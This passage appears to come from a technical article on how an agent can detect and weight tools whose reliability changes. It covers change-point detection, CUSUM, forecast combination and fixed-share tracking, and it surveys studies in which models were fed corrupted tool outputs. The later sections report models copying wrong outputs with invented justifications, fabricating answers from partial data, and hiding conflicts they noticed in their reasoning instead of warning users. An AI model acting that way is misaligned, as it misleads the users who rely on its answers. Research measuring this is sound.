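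5. It predicts the next output by averaging the runs' estimates of reliability, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the agent is at first certain that its 200 checked outputs, including 10 errors, form a single run, and that it starts each new run with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With a hazard rate of 1 in 100, the probability that the lookup has changed is 8% after one error, 53% after two in a row and 93% after three. Each error shifts belief towards a recent change because an error has a probability of about 5% if the long run is continuing, but 50% or more if a new run has just begun. The long record then loses its influence all at once, whereas a forgetting factor would reduce it gradually.

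The starting counts of a new run should be chosen carefully. After those three errors the predicted reliability is only 26%, so the agent would take a "yes" as evidence that the item is sold out. That is an overreaction if most failing tools are still right more than half the time. Starting each run with six imaginary successes and four imaginary failures raises the predicted reliability to 54%.

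The list grows by one entry per checked output. Adams and MacKay keep it short by dropping run lengths whose total probability is negligible. Their hazard rate may also depend on the time since the last change, which suits a tool whose maker releases a new version every Monday. They tried the method on measurements from a drilled well, daily stock returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters. None of these resembles a software tool, but a record of correct and wrong outputs is simpler data. A more serious mismatch is their assumption that the parameters before and after a change are unrelated. A repaired lookup usually returns to its old 95%, and an agent that has discarded the old record has to learn that figure again.

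### Delay and false alarms

How quickly could any method notice the drop? The CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, gives a clear answer, and it needs no hazard rate. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for monitoring production. The agent keeps a score W that starts at zero, and after each checked output it sets

new W = max(0, W + log-likelihood ratio of "degraded" against "sound")

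For the lookup, an error adds log 8, or 2.08, to the score, and a correct output subtracts 0.46. While the lookup is reliable, the score keeps falling back to zero. After its reliability drops, the score climbs, and the agent raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold b. Because the score can't go below zero, a long run of correct outputs doesn't offset later errors.

A threshold of b = log M ensures that a sound tool causes a false alarm no more than once in M checked calls on average. For M = 1,000 the threshold is 6.9, which the score reaches from zero when, for example, four errors fall within seven checked calls. Veeravalli and Banerjee give the delay for large M as roughly

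log M / D

where D is the information per check: the average amount that an output from the degraded tool adds to the score before any reset to zero. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains the formula as a budget. A low rate of false alarms requires log M units of evidence, and each check supplies D of them. In the example, D = 0.6 × log(0.60/0.95) + 0.4 × log(0.40/0.05) = 0.56, so the delay is about 12 checked calls. If feedback arrives for only one output in ten, that means about 120 calls, most of which the agent has already acted on.

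Fewer false alarms are cheap, since one per 10,000 checks instead of one per 1,000 adds only about four checks to the delay. Small changes are very expensive to detect, as the same formula shows for tests tuned to each new level:

| Reliability falls from 95% to | Information per check | Delay in checked calls | Delay in calls, if one in ten is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.56 | 12 | 120 |
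| 80% | 0.14 | 49 | 490 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 330 | 3,300 |

In the last case the lookup's errors have doubled, and an agent may finish its task before it has enough evidence to notice. A test does even worse if it is tuned to the wrong level. If the agent expects accuracy to fall to 60% and it falls only to 90%, correct outputs subtract more from the score in total than errors add, so the score does not tend to rise.

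Veeravalli and Banerjee describe tests that cover a range of possible new error rates and achieve the same delay in the limit of rare false alarms, though the agent must store past outputs to run them. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) provides evidence that this works for language models. It tracked question-answering systems with a monitor that was not given the error rate after a change. The monitor detected changes as often as CUSUM with the true rate supplied, except when the new rate was close to the level the operator tolerated. Within 5,000 queries, it raised an alarm in all 210 replays with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 with a benign shift or no shift.

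The formula describes the best case, in which the agent knows exactly how probable each observation is before and after the change. Itkin applied it to a harder problem, detecting when a language model begins to hallucinate from 33 measurements per token (a word or piece of a word). The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Most of the gap arose because the detector's learned score captured less than a quarter of the information in the measurements. A shipped or cancelled order is a much clearer signal, but an agent that relies on vaguer signs of trouble should expect delays well above the minimum.

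An agent that can request checks, for example by asking a worker to look at the shelf, can choose when to make them. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version of the two-state filter with two thresholds. While p is below the lower threshold, the agent makes no checks and p rises at the hazard rate. Once p passes that threshold, the agent checks every output until p falls below it again or reaches the upper threshold, which triggers an alarm. With normally distributed measurements and a moderate false-alarm rate, this rule skipped more than half of the observations before the change, and its detection delay was within 10% of the delay under constant checking.

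Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that deployed language models need alarms of this kind, and that after an alarm, old accuracy estimates may have to be suspended and rebuilt from new data.

### Learning how often tools change

The filter and the run-length method both need a hazard rate, and the rate chosen affects how an agent interprets the first few errors. The table shows the probability that the lookup has degraded under three assumed rates.

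| Assumed hazard rate | After a long correct run, before the next check | After one error | After two in a row | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27% | 75% | 96% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 18% | 65% | 94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% | 13% |

An agent that assumes a hazard rate of 1 in 10 largely stops trusting a sound lookup after each isolated error, about once in 20 checks. One that assumes 1 in 10,000 needs four errors in a row before it considers a change more likely than not. When feedback is plentiful, assuming too low a rate does less harm than assuming too high a rate. Each error multiplies the odds of a change by eight, so a rate that is a hundred times too low delays detection by little more than two further errors. When feedback is rare, those errors can take a long time to appear.

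People seem to learn this rate from experience. In 2007, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants had the volatile phase first. From the choices, the researchers estimated each person's learning rate, the fraction of the gap between expectation and outcome by which a person corrects the expectation. (A forgetting factor of 0.95 corresponds to a learning rate of 0.05.)

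Participants had higher learning rates in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. The researchers compared them with an ideal Bayesian learner that estimated the current odds, how fast they were changing, and how much that rate was itself likely to change. The ideal learner's average learning rates were within one standard error of the participants'. It also predicted people's choices better than models with learning rates fitted to each person, even though it had no learning rate to fit.

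People behave similarly when the source is an adviser, which is closer to a tool. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, participants in a lottery task could follow an adviser or their own experience of the cards. They took the advice less often and wagered less when conditions were volatile.

An agent could learn the hazard rate by running several filters with different rates and giving more weight to those that predict the checked outputs better. This works only if changes are frequent enough to learn from. A lookup that fails once a year gives the agent almost no information about its hazard rate. The agent then has to estimate the rate from the provider's changelog, the history of similar tools, or another such source.

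The agent must also distinguish a tool that keeps changing from one that makes random errors. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning*, point out that both produce surprising outcomes but call for opposite responses. The agent should give recent outputs more weight if the tool keeps changing, and average over a longer record if its errors are random. People often confuse the two. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants correctly raised their learning rates when outcomes became more volatile, but they also raised them when outcomes became noisier, which called for lower rates.

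The order of a tool's errors helps distinguish constant reliability from changing reliability, but an agent that stores only totals loses this evidence. For example, one lookup might have a constant accuracy of 77.5%, while another alternates between long spells at 95% and equally long spells at 60%. Both err on 22.5% of calls overall. After an error, the first has a 22.5% chance of erring on the next call, while the second has a 36% chance because its errors cluster in the bad spells.

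Even with the right hazard rate, tracking recent outputs is not always worthwhile. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* calculated the best fixed learning rate for yes/no data at each hazard rate. The best learning rate generally rises with the hazard rate, but falls to nearly zero when changes happen on almost every trial. The latest output then does not help predict the next one, so the long-run average is the best available estimate.

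### Changes that leave no trace

Every method so far uses checked outputs. Without them, the agent can only observe the queries it sends and the answers it gets, and some changes in reliability don't show up in either. For example, when half of all items are in stock, a degraded lookup can still report half of them in stock, just as a sound one would. The outputs alone don't show which items got the wrong answer.

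*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that any monitoring score is calculated from the observed data, so if the distribution of those data stays the same, the distribution of the score does too, however sophisticated the calculation. The study tested this on automated risk decisions by altering only the relation between cases and their correct labels, and none of its label-free measures changed.

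In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) proves a version of the result for systems that estimate their own chance of error on each prediction, and tests it on images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, pooling these estimates over 10,000 images detected visible corruption with a score of 0.955. When the images stayed the same and only their correct labels changed, the score was exactly 0.5. An agent that averages its own doubts about a tool's answers faces the same limit. In the paper's main case, a model that ranked stocks, Sanderink addressed this by using outcomes earlier. A monitor based on partial returns raised an alarm a median of 25 trading days before a slow-moving average of the model's realised performance did.

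Many changes leave a trace, but it can be ambiguous. For example, the share of "yes" answers rises from 23% to 44% for items with a 20% chance of being in stock. By the CUSUM formula, an agent that knows both figures could notice this rise in about 65 calls without any feedback, sooner than it could by relying on feedback from one call in ten. But restocking also produces more "yes" answers, so only checking the shelves can show whether the stock or the lookup has changed.

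An independent source can partly replace feedback. Suppose the agent compares every answer with a supplier's feed that is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the lookup. The two disagree on 14% of calls before the lookup degrades and 42% after, and the agent needs about 30 calls to detect the change. The disagreement does not show which of the two has changed. A second model's judgements can also supplement a few real checks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a small number of human labels with another model's judgements of a question-answering system. When the questions became too hard for the system, the combination significantly shortened the average time to an alarm, and false alarms stayed below the 15% limit.

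Without feedback or a comparison, the agent has only its assumed hazard rate. If that rate is 1 in 100 per call, the probability that the lookup has degraded rises from about 2% after the last check to 41% after 50 unchecked calls, and the average reliability falls to 81%. The agent should then give the next "yes" about a quarter of the likelihood ratio it had when the record was fresh, whether or not the lookup has actually changed.

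## What does research on combining forecasts say about changing sources?

Forecasters often have several predictions of the same quantity from sources whose accuracy changes over time. They have studied how to combine these predictions since the 1960s. Their results apply to an agent that can get estimates of the same quantity from more than one tool. Suppose the shop's agent also tells customers how many days a delivery will take. The carrier provides one estimate and an independent tracking service provides another. When the parcel arrives, the agent can measure how far off each estimate was.

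### The best weights for two sources

Let σ₁² and σ₂² be the error variances of the two sources, which are their average squared errors if neither source tends to be too high or too low. If the agent gives the first source a weight of w and the second 1 − w, the combined estimate has an error variance of

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out the weight that makes this variance as small as possible:

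w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

When the errors are independent, ρ is zero and each source's weight is inversely proportional to its variance. If the carrier is typically off by one day and the tracker by two, their variances are 1 and 4, and the best weights are 0.8 for the carrier and 0.2 for the tracker. Suppose the carrier's data feed then partly fails and its typical error grows to three days, a variance of 9. The table shows the combined variance under three sets of weights.

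| Weights (carrier, tracker) | Variance before the change | Variance after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2, best before | 0.80 | 5.92 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.31 and 0.69, best after | 2.01 | 2.77 |

After the change, the old weights do worse than the tracker alone, which has a variance of 4. Compared with the old weights, equal weights raise the variance by 0.45 while the carrier is sound and lower it by 2.67 once it has degraded. An agent that never updates its weights therefore does better with equal weights if the carrier is degraded more than about 14% of the time.

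An agent that only suspects a change can use the carrier's average variance, which is 1 + 8q, where q is the agent's probability that the carrier has degraded. If q is 20%, the carrier's best weight falls from 0.8 to 0.61, and if q is 37.5%, the two sources should get equal weights. The gap between the estimates is also evidence. If they differ by six days and the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the carrier has degraded rises from 20% to 59%, because such a gap is much less likely when both sources are sound. The carrier's weight should then drop to about one half. This calculation assumes that only the carrier can fail, since the gap does not show which source is wrong.

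Correlated errors make the weights more extreme. With a correlation of 0.5 and the original variances of 1 and 4, the tracker's best weight is zero. With a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 1.33 for the carrier and −0.33 for the tracker. The tracker's errors are then mostly larger versions of the carrier's, so subtracting some of the tracker's estimate cancels part of the carrier's error. These weights are risky if a source changes. If the carrier's variance rises to 9 and the correlation stays at 0.8, they give a combined variance of 12.2, compared with 5.65 for equal weights.

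In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan showed that ordinary regression can estimate the weights from past cases. The agent chooses the values of w₀, w₁ and w₂ that minimise the squared errors in

outcome = w₀ + w₁ × (first estimate) + w₂ × (second estimate) + error

If the constant w₀ is zero and the other two weights must add up to 1, the regression reproduces Bates and Granger's weights. Granger and Ramanathan preferred to drop both restrictions, which also lets the regression correct for a biased source. For example, if a price tool starts to leave out a 20% tax, it returns five-sixths of the true price, and a weight of 1.2 restores the full amount. The constant can correct for a fixed omission, such as a delivery fee. But the regression can estimate these corrections only from outcomes after the change, and each correction causes an error once the tool's maker fixes the fault.

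### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Forecasters don't know the variances and correlations, so they estimate them from past errors. The resulting weights often do worse than a simple average, a result Stock and Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews five decades of this research and finds that simple averages remain competitive. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly data.

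One explanation is estimation error. Suppose two sources have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights, 0.6 and 0.4, give a combined variance of 0.600, only slightly better than the 0.625 from equal weights. If an agent estimates the weights from n past outcomes, random error in those estimates adds roughly 0.58/n to the variance, so it needs about two dozen outcomes to beat the simple average. With variances of 1 and 4, the best weights improve on equal weights by much more, and a handful of outcomes is enough.

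Correlations between sources are also hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues describe follow-up studies from 1974 and 1983 in which weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that tried to account for them. The error from estimating weights also rises with the number of sources. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, distinguish matching the best single source from finding the best mixture of sources. With K sources and T outcomes, the unavoidable extra error for the first goal is proportional to log(K)/T. For the second, it is proportional to K log(1 + T/K)/T when T is large, which grows much faster as sources are added.

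Qian and colleagues also dispute the simple average's reputation for robustness, because in published comparisons someone has usually removed the poor forecasts beforehand. They simulated this selection with regression models of different sizes, and compared the simple average with AFTER, a method that aims to match the best single forecast. In one setting, AFTER's error was 0.2% lower than the simple average's when they kept only the top 10% of the models, and 5.5% lower when they kept the top 80%. A developer makes a similar selection when choosing an agent's tools, but a chosen tool can silently become unreliable and stay in use.

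Redundant sources also harm the simple average. In the delivery example, equal weights gave a variance of 1.25 before the change. If the agent adds a second tool that copies the tracker and averages all three estimates, the tracker's errors get two-thirds of the weight and the variance rises to 1.89. When Qian and colleagues added a duplicate forecast to their simulations, the simple average also got worse, while AFTER's performance hardly changed.

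### Weights that follow a change

The other main explanation for the puzzle is instability. Sources can change, so weights estimated from old data may no longer suit them. Bates and Granger had already proposed ways to allow for this in 1969, including using only the most recent errors or discounting older errors gradually, as a forgetting factor does.

In the delivery example, suppose the agent sets its weights from the two sources' average squared errors over the last 20 parcels. After the carrier degrades, these weights become better than equal ones once about eight more parcels have arrived. If the agent instead averages over its whole record of 200 parcels, this takes about 120 more parcels. While nothing changes, the short window adds only about 3% to the variance, because the agent estimates only two variances and treats the errors as independent.

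*Structural change and the combination of forecasts* (Diebold and Pauly, 1987) extended this idea to regression. One of its methods re-estimates the weights over a moving window and can give recent errors more influence. Another lets the weights vary over time, either along a smooth curve or at random. In numerical examples with several kinds of change, both approaches could greatly reduce the variance of the forecast errors. But Wang and colleagues warn that the moving-window and discounting schemes can work quite poorly when nothing changes, because they discard useful data.

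The window matters more for some methods than for others. Qian and colleagues simulated a series of 150 values, changing the rule that generated them after the 50th and 100th. They made predictions with six forecasting models, which used between one and six of the previous values. They then combined the predictions in several ways and measured the errors over the last 100 values, repeating the experiment 100 times. The table gives each method's average squared error relative to that of the simple average, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

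| Data used to set the weights | Regression | Bates–Granger, ignoring correlations | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past data | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Last 40 values | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Last 20 values | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With all past data, the simple average beat every other method. With only the last 20 values, AFTER was the best and regression by far the worst, although regression's figure of 1.64 is imprecise (standard error 0.42). A shorter window removes outdated evidence but makes the estimates noisier, and the noise affects regression most because it estimates the best mixture of all six forecasts.

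In *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data*, Chen and Maung (2020) choose the window length that would have best predicted past outcomes. In their simulations, this method outperformed existing ones when the relations between forecasts and outcomes changed. The theory assumes that the best weights change smoothly, which may suit a database that slowly becomes outdated, but not a tool whose maker replaces its underlying model overnight.

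An agent can also leave the weights alone and correct the combined estimate. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, add half of the last combined error to the next forecast. Their first example, taken from Bates and Granger, is monthly forecasts of air travel in 1953. The two original methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their average had 150. The correction reduced this to 103 because the errors tended to keep the same sign from one month to the next. If a delivery service starts leaving out weekends, its estimates will also be repeatedly too low, and the correction would remove half of that bias.

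The correction can become harmful when the pattern of errors changes. Liu and Vasnev ran 5,000 simulations of two forecasts over 120 periods, with a change halfway through. In one design, 80% of the first forecast's error and 60% of the second's initially carried over to the next period, and these shares then fell to 20% and 10%. Large gains in the first half meant that the correction lowered the mean squared error by 27% over the whole sample. After the change, however, it raised the error by 11%, because it kept adjusting for a pattern that had mostly disappeared.

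Estimating the size of the correction from all past data made the loss worse, raising the error by 21% after the change and by 35% in the first 12 periods. When the carry-over increased instead, both versions helped, and the fixed correction again did better. An evaluation that averages over a long period can therefore favour a method that is already making forecasts worse, so a developer should separately examine the errors that follow a suspected change.

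### Following the best source

Computer scientists study a related problem called prediction with expert advice, in which an "expert" is any source of predictions. They make no assumption about how the sources produce their errors. The learner aims for a small regret, which is its total loss minus that of a reference strategy, such as always following the source that turns out to be best.

A standard method, exponential weights, starts with equal weights p for all N sources. After each outcome, every source has a loss ℓ, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The learner multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks with the loss,

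v = p × e^(−ηℓ)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The constant η determines how much one error matters. Bayes' rule is a special case, in which the sources state probabilities and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. For this logarithmic loss, Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) give a regret of at most ln N against the best single source, however many predictions there are.

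This guarantee is of little use if the best source changes. Suppose the agent compares the stock lookup, which is right 95% of the time, with a second catalogue that is right 80% of the time. After 200 checked answers, the lookup has made about 10 errors and the catalogue about 40. With η = 1, the lookup's weight is e³⁰ (about ten trillion) times the catalogue's. If the lookup's reliability then falls to 60%, it makes on average only one more error than the catalogue in every five checks, so it takes about 150 checks for the two weights to become equal. For most of that time, the agent follows the worse source almost completely.

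Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with a rule called fixed share. After the update above, the learner puts a small fraction α of the total weight into a pool and divides it equally among the sources:

new p = α/N + (1 − α)v

With two sources and α = 0.01, the catalogue's weight never falls below 0.5%. Its weight exceeds the lookup's once the lookup has made six more errors than the catalogue since the change. That takes at most 30 checks on average, regardless of how long the earlier record was.

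The fraction α plays the same part as a hazard rate. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, show that the rule is equivalent to assuming that, at each step, there is a probability α that a new source, drawn at random, becomes the best one to follow. For logarithmic loss, they compare the learner with someone who knows in advance which source to follow and when to switch. If that person switches k times in T predictions, the learner's extra loss is at most

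−k ln α − (T − 1 − k) ln(1 − α) + (k + 1) ln N

The first two terms account for not knowing when to switch, and the last accounts for not knowing which source to choose. With three sources, 1,000 predictions, one switch and α = 0.001, the bound is 10.1. This means the probability the learner gives the actual outcome is, on average, at most about 1% lower than the one given by the best source at the time. Setting α ten times too high raises the bound only to 16.8.

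The guarantee is much weaker when the learner only counts errors than when sources state their confidence. In *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) prove a bound for losses between 0 and 1. In the same case, it allows about 91 extra errors in 1,000 predictions, even with the best settings. The bound covers every possible sequence, including one arranged to mislead the learner, so the actual number is usually lower.

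Regret is also only a relative measure. If the lookup and the catalogue both become useless, an agent that follows the better of the two has low regret but still gives bad answers. Herbster and Warmuth add that their algorithms do not identify the best division of the sequence into segments, so an agent needs a separate test to report when a tool changed.

An agent that has learned a correction for each source, such as the factor of 1.2 for a missing tax, also has to choose whether to keep what it has learned when it switches sources. Koolen and van Erven developed versions of fixed share that discard everything learned so far at each switch, with the same bound on the extra loss. Discarding helps when old data would distort the new correction. They point out that it can hurt when the data follow one pattern throughout, because a source that has learned from more of the data then predicts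 better.

The learner can treat a combination of forecasts as one more source. Qian and colleagues apply AFTER a second time, to three candidates: the simple average, a regression and the forecast from the first use of AFTER. They prove that the result is nearly as accurate as the simple average, the regression or the best original forecast, whichever is most accurate. An agent that uses fixed share could likewise add the simple average to its sources, and would then shift towards equal weights whenever these have recently worked best.

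### What an agent can use

All the methods that learn weights need outcomes soon enough to use them. Liu and Vasnev tested their correction on economists' forecasts of US unemployment from 1969 to 2025, leaving out the pandemic years. The correction reduced the typical error by 14% when it used the error from the previous forecast, but forecasters do not yet know that error when they make the next one. With the latest error they could have known, the reduction was only 1%. An agent that makes 50 delivery promises before the first parcel arrives likewise makes each one without knowing how wrong the earlier ones were.

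Exponential weights and fixed share also need an answer from every source each time. An agent that calls only the lookup learns nothing about the catalogue's reliability, even if it later finds out whether the item was in stock. Calling every source takes time and money, so an agent might do it only for important questions or for a sample of calls. A single task rarely provides enough outcomes to estimate weights well, but a harness that keeps the record across tasks can collect enough.

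Many tool calls have only one source. The agent can use its own estimate as a second, but averaging the two assumes that both scatter around the correct value. In the earlier laptop example, the agent remembers a price of 1,200 dollars and the tool returns 899. The average, about 1,050 dollars, is wrong whichever of the two is right. The agent has to choose between explanations for the difference, as in Bayes' rule. It also has to do this for names, dates and other answers that can't be meaningfully averaged.

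With three or more sources, the median needs no data on past outcomes and protects against one very bad source. If three tools return prices of 899, 1,195 and 1,205 dollars, the mean is 1,100 and the median is 1,195. Suppose three sources have independent, normally distributed errors, each with a variance of 1. The mean has a variance of 0.33 and the median has a variance of 0.45, so the median is somewhat less accurate while all three sources are sound. If one source's variance increases to 100, the mean's variance rises to 11.3, while the median's stays just below 1.

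The evidence from real forecasts does not clearly favour the mean or the median. Wang and colleagues cite studies that support the mean, others that support the median, and one that found no significant difference. They also describe evidence for trimmed means, which drop the most extreme values before averaging, especially when the forecasts differ widely. Those comparisons mostly involve competent forecasters, whereas a tool with a silent fault can be wrong by any amount. An agent without feedback therefore has good reason to prefer the median, provided that most of its sources are sound and do not share the same error. If two of three tools read the same stale database, the median will usually be the stale value.

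## How often do agents accept wrong tool outputs?

The methods described so far give less weight to doubtful outputs. Researchers measure how much weight language models actually give to tool outputs by supplying some that are known to be wrong and counting how often the error reaches the final answer.

In 2024, Sun and colleagues gave five models 300 short arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. When the models answered directly and had no hint that the calculator might be wrong, accuracy ranged from 16% for Command-R to 84% for Gemini-1.5. Some models did far worse than they did without the calculator, and often copied the wrong number with an invented justification. In another test, half of the outputs were correct and the models only had to accept or reject each one. They did better on this task. GPT-3.5, which had answered 23% of the problems correctly, made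 the right decision on 79% of the outputs. The models could therefore detect many errors that they would otherwise have copied.

The second study, *ClashEval* (2024) by Wu, Wu and Zou, tested how models respond to wrong passages placed in the prompt. According to Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, *ClashEval* measured how often models followed such a passage when their own answer had been correct, and how that rate varied with the size of the error and the model's prior confidence. In both early studies, the researchers chose what the model read, whereas in later tests the agent calls the tools itself and can search again or check a result before it answers.

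### Corrupting three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools. For each tool, they took a correct output and changed only the part that answered the question.

The first tool was web search, which agents used to answer 418 factual questions, writing their own queries. Another model rewrote the real search results to support a wrong answer. In the most plausible version, the wrong answer had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. The second tool was a sub-agent, another model that summarised a document for the agent in five sentences, one of which was false. For example, a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer described the design as based on convolution instead of attention. The third tool ran the agent's code on 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every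 number the code printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which an agent puts the tool's wrong output into its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table shows averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
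|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents were less likely to adopt implausible errors. When the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents adopted it only 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers 36.9% of the time. With the code executor, agents adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers that had the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They also adopted fewer wrong sums (13.0%) than wrong logarithms (57.1%), which are harder to check without a calculator.

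A model that resisted one tool's errors could still accept another's. Muse-Glimmer-30B had the lowest override rate with the code executor (4.7%), but its rate with web search was 59.1%. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest rate with both tools, at 60.2% with the code executor and 76.4% with web search. Models also accepted errors about facts that never change. All 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

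Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test on four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each model answered 90 questions once without the tool and once with altered results. Adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. The override rates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 14% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 5. They also rely on one correct answer per question without the tool, which may have been a lucky guess. Still, the test shows that the problem extends beyond small models.

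Errors matter more when a task combines tools. In another test, six models had to look up a literary fact, use a table to convert it to a number, and do a calculation. They solved at least 98% of the tasks when the tool outputs were correct. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 26.2% if a sub-agent supplied the fact and to 19.8% if web search did.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

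Yang and colleagues then gave six of the models the same wrong information in a user's message instead of a tool result. This made little difference for search results and summaries. For calculations, the adoption rate fell from 40.2% when the number came from the code executor to 1.8% when it came from the user, and the override rate fell from 39.4% to 0.2%.

So these models could do most of the arithmetic themselves but largely stopped relying on their own calculation when they had a tool. With the code executor, however, the agent had also written and run the code itself, and the prompt told it to use the tool. Some of the difference may come from following that instruction.

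Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in a more closely matched comparison. They tested nine models on multi-step arithmetic and presented the same wrong value either as a tool result or as a user's statement. All nine adopted it more often when it was presented as a tool result. Models were also more likely to adopt a number when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points, although the models had no evidence that a calculator existed.

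Under Bayes' rule, a model's earlier preference for one answer over another keeps its full weight of 1 when new evidence arrives. In the nine models measured, that weight was between 0.30 and 0.85 when the new value came from a user, and between 0.00 and 0.44 when it came from a tool. At zero, the earlier preference has no effect on the model's final choice. In these models, a tool result therefore adds support for the returned value and also reduces the influence of what the model believed before.

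Models were also more easily misled by errors they were inclined to make themselves. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time and other comparable wrong answers 6.4% of the time. An agent that uses a similar model as a tool will therefore tend to accept the errors the two models share.

### Questioning an output and passing it on

An agent that adopts a wrong output may still have noticed a problem. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, most models made more tool calls when the outputs were corrupted, and nearly all did so with the code executor. Repeating the calculation did not help, because the researchers multiplied the outputs by the same factor throughout each problem. An agent could have exposed the fault by having the code print a number it already knew, such as 1.

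The reasoning of two Qwen models gives more direct evidence because its full text is available. In runs where these models adopted a wrong number from the code executor, the reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time for the smaller model and 96.0% for the larger one. It contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of these runs, respectively. The smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 runs, and the larger one in 12 of 173. Some of the "conflicts" were only remarks about rounding or formatting, but that cannot explain why the correct value appeared in the reasoning and not in the answer.

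Across web search and the code executor, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a wrong output warned the user about it. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned users in about half of its search answers. Excluding that model, the share was 1.5%.

Kawada and Kellis also found that models can reject an answer when checking it and still use it when solving the problem. In one set of logic puzzles, they first asked models whether a proposed solution satisfied all the conditions. They then asked the models to solve the puzzle, giving them the same solution as outside evidence. The 12 models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions they had correctly rejected. An agent that detects an error therefore also has to use that judgement when it writes its answer, or at least report it.

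### Partial data and denied access

Kaynar and colleagues tested faults less artificial than rewritten outputs by running four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They introduced nine types of fault, from timeouts to truncated data, and graded 2,100 runs against the correct answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The share of fabricated answers ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

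The rate of fabricated answers varied widely by type of fault. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. When the system denied access to a file, 15.3% did, and in 78.1% the agent reported no result. The true rate for partial data may be higher, because the fault did not change the output in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. In one of these, there was only one row to return.

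Different faults affected different tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran a controlled version that kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message denying access. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. For Llama-3.1-8B the rates were 37% and 33% respectively, so how much an explicit error helps depends on the agent.

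The researchers conclude that agents usually accept degraded data when they first receive it. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. This evidence is indirect, since an agent could notice the problem and turn to another source without repeating the call. Only 27.8% of these 554 runs ended in fabrication. Still, the agents seldom tested a suspicious output by requesting it again. The researchers could not tell whether repeating the call would have helped, and they designed the partial-data fault to persist on a second call.

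### How often agents notice a fault

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether models noticed a fault separately from their final result. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 trials. Most trials included a fault in one tool call partway through the task. Three of the four types of fault were loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input. In the fourth, silent type, the call succeeded but returned a number changed by 20% to 60%, a list with an item missing, or a wrong field.

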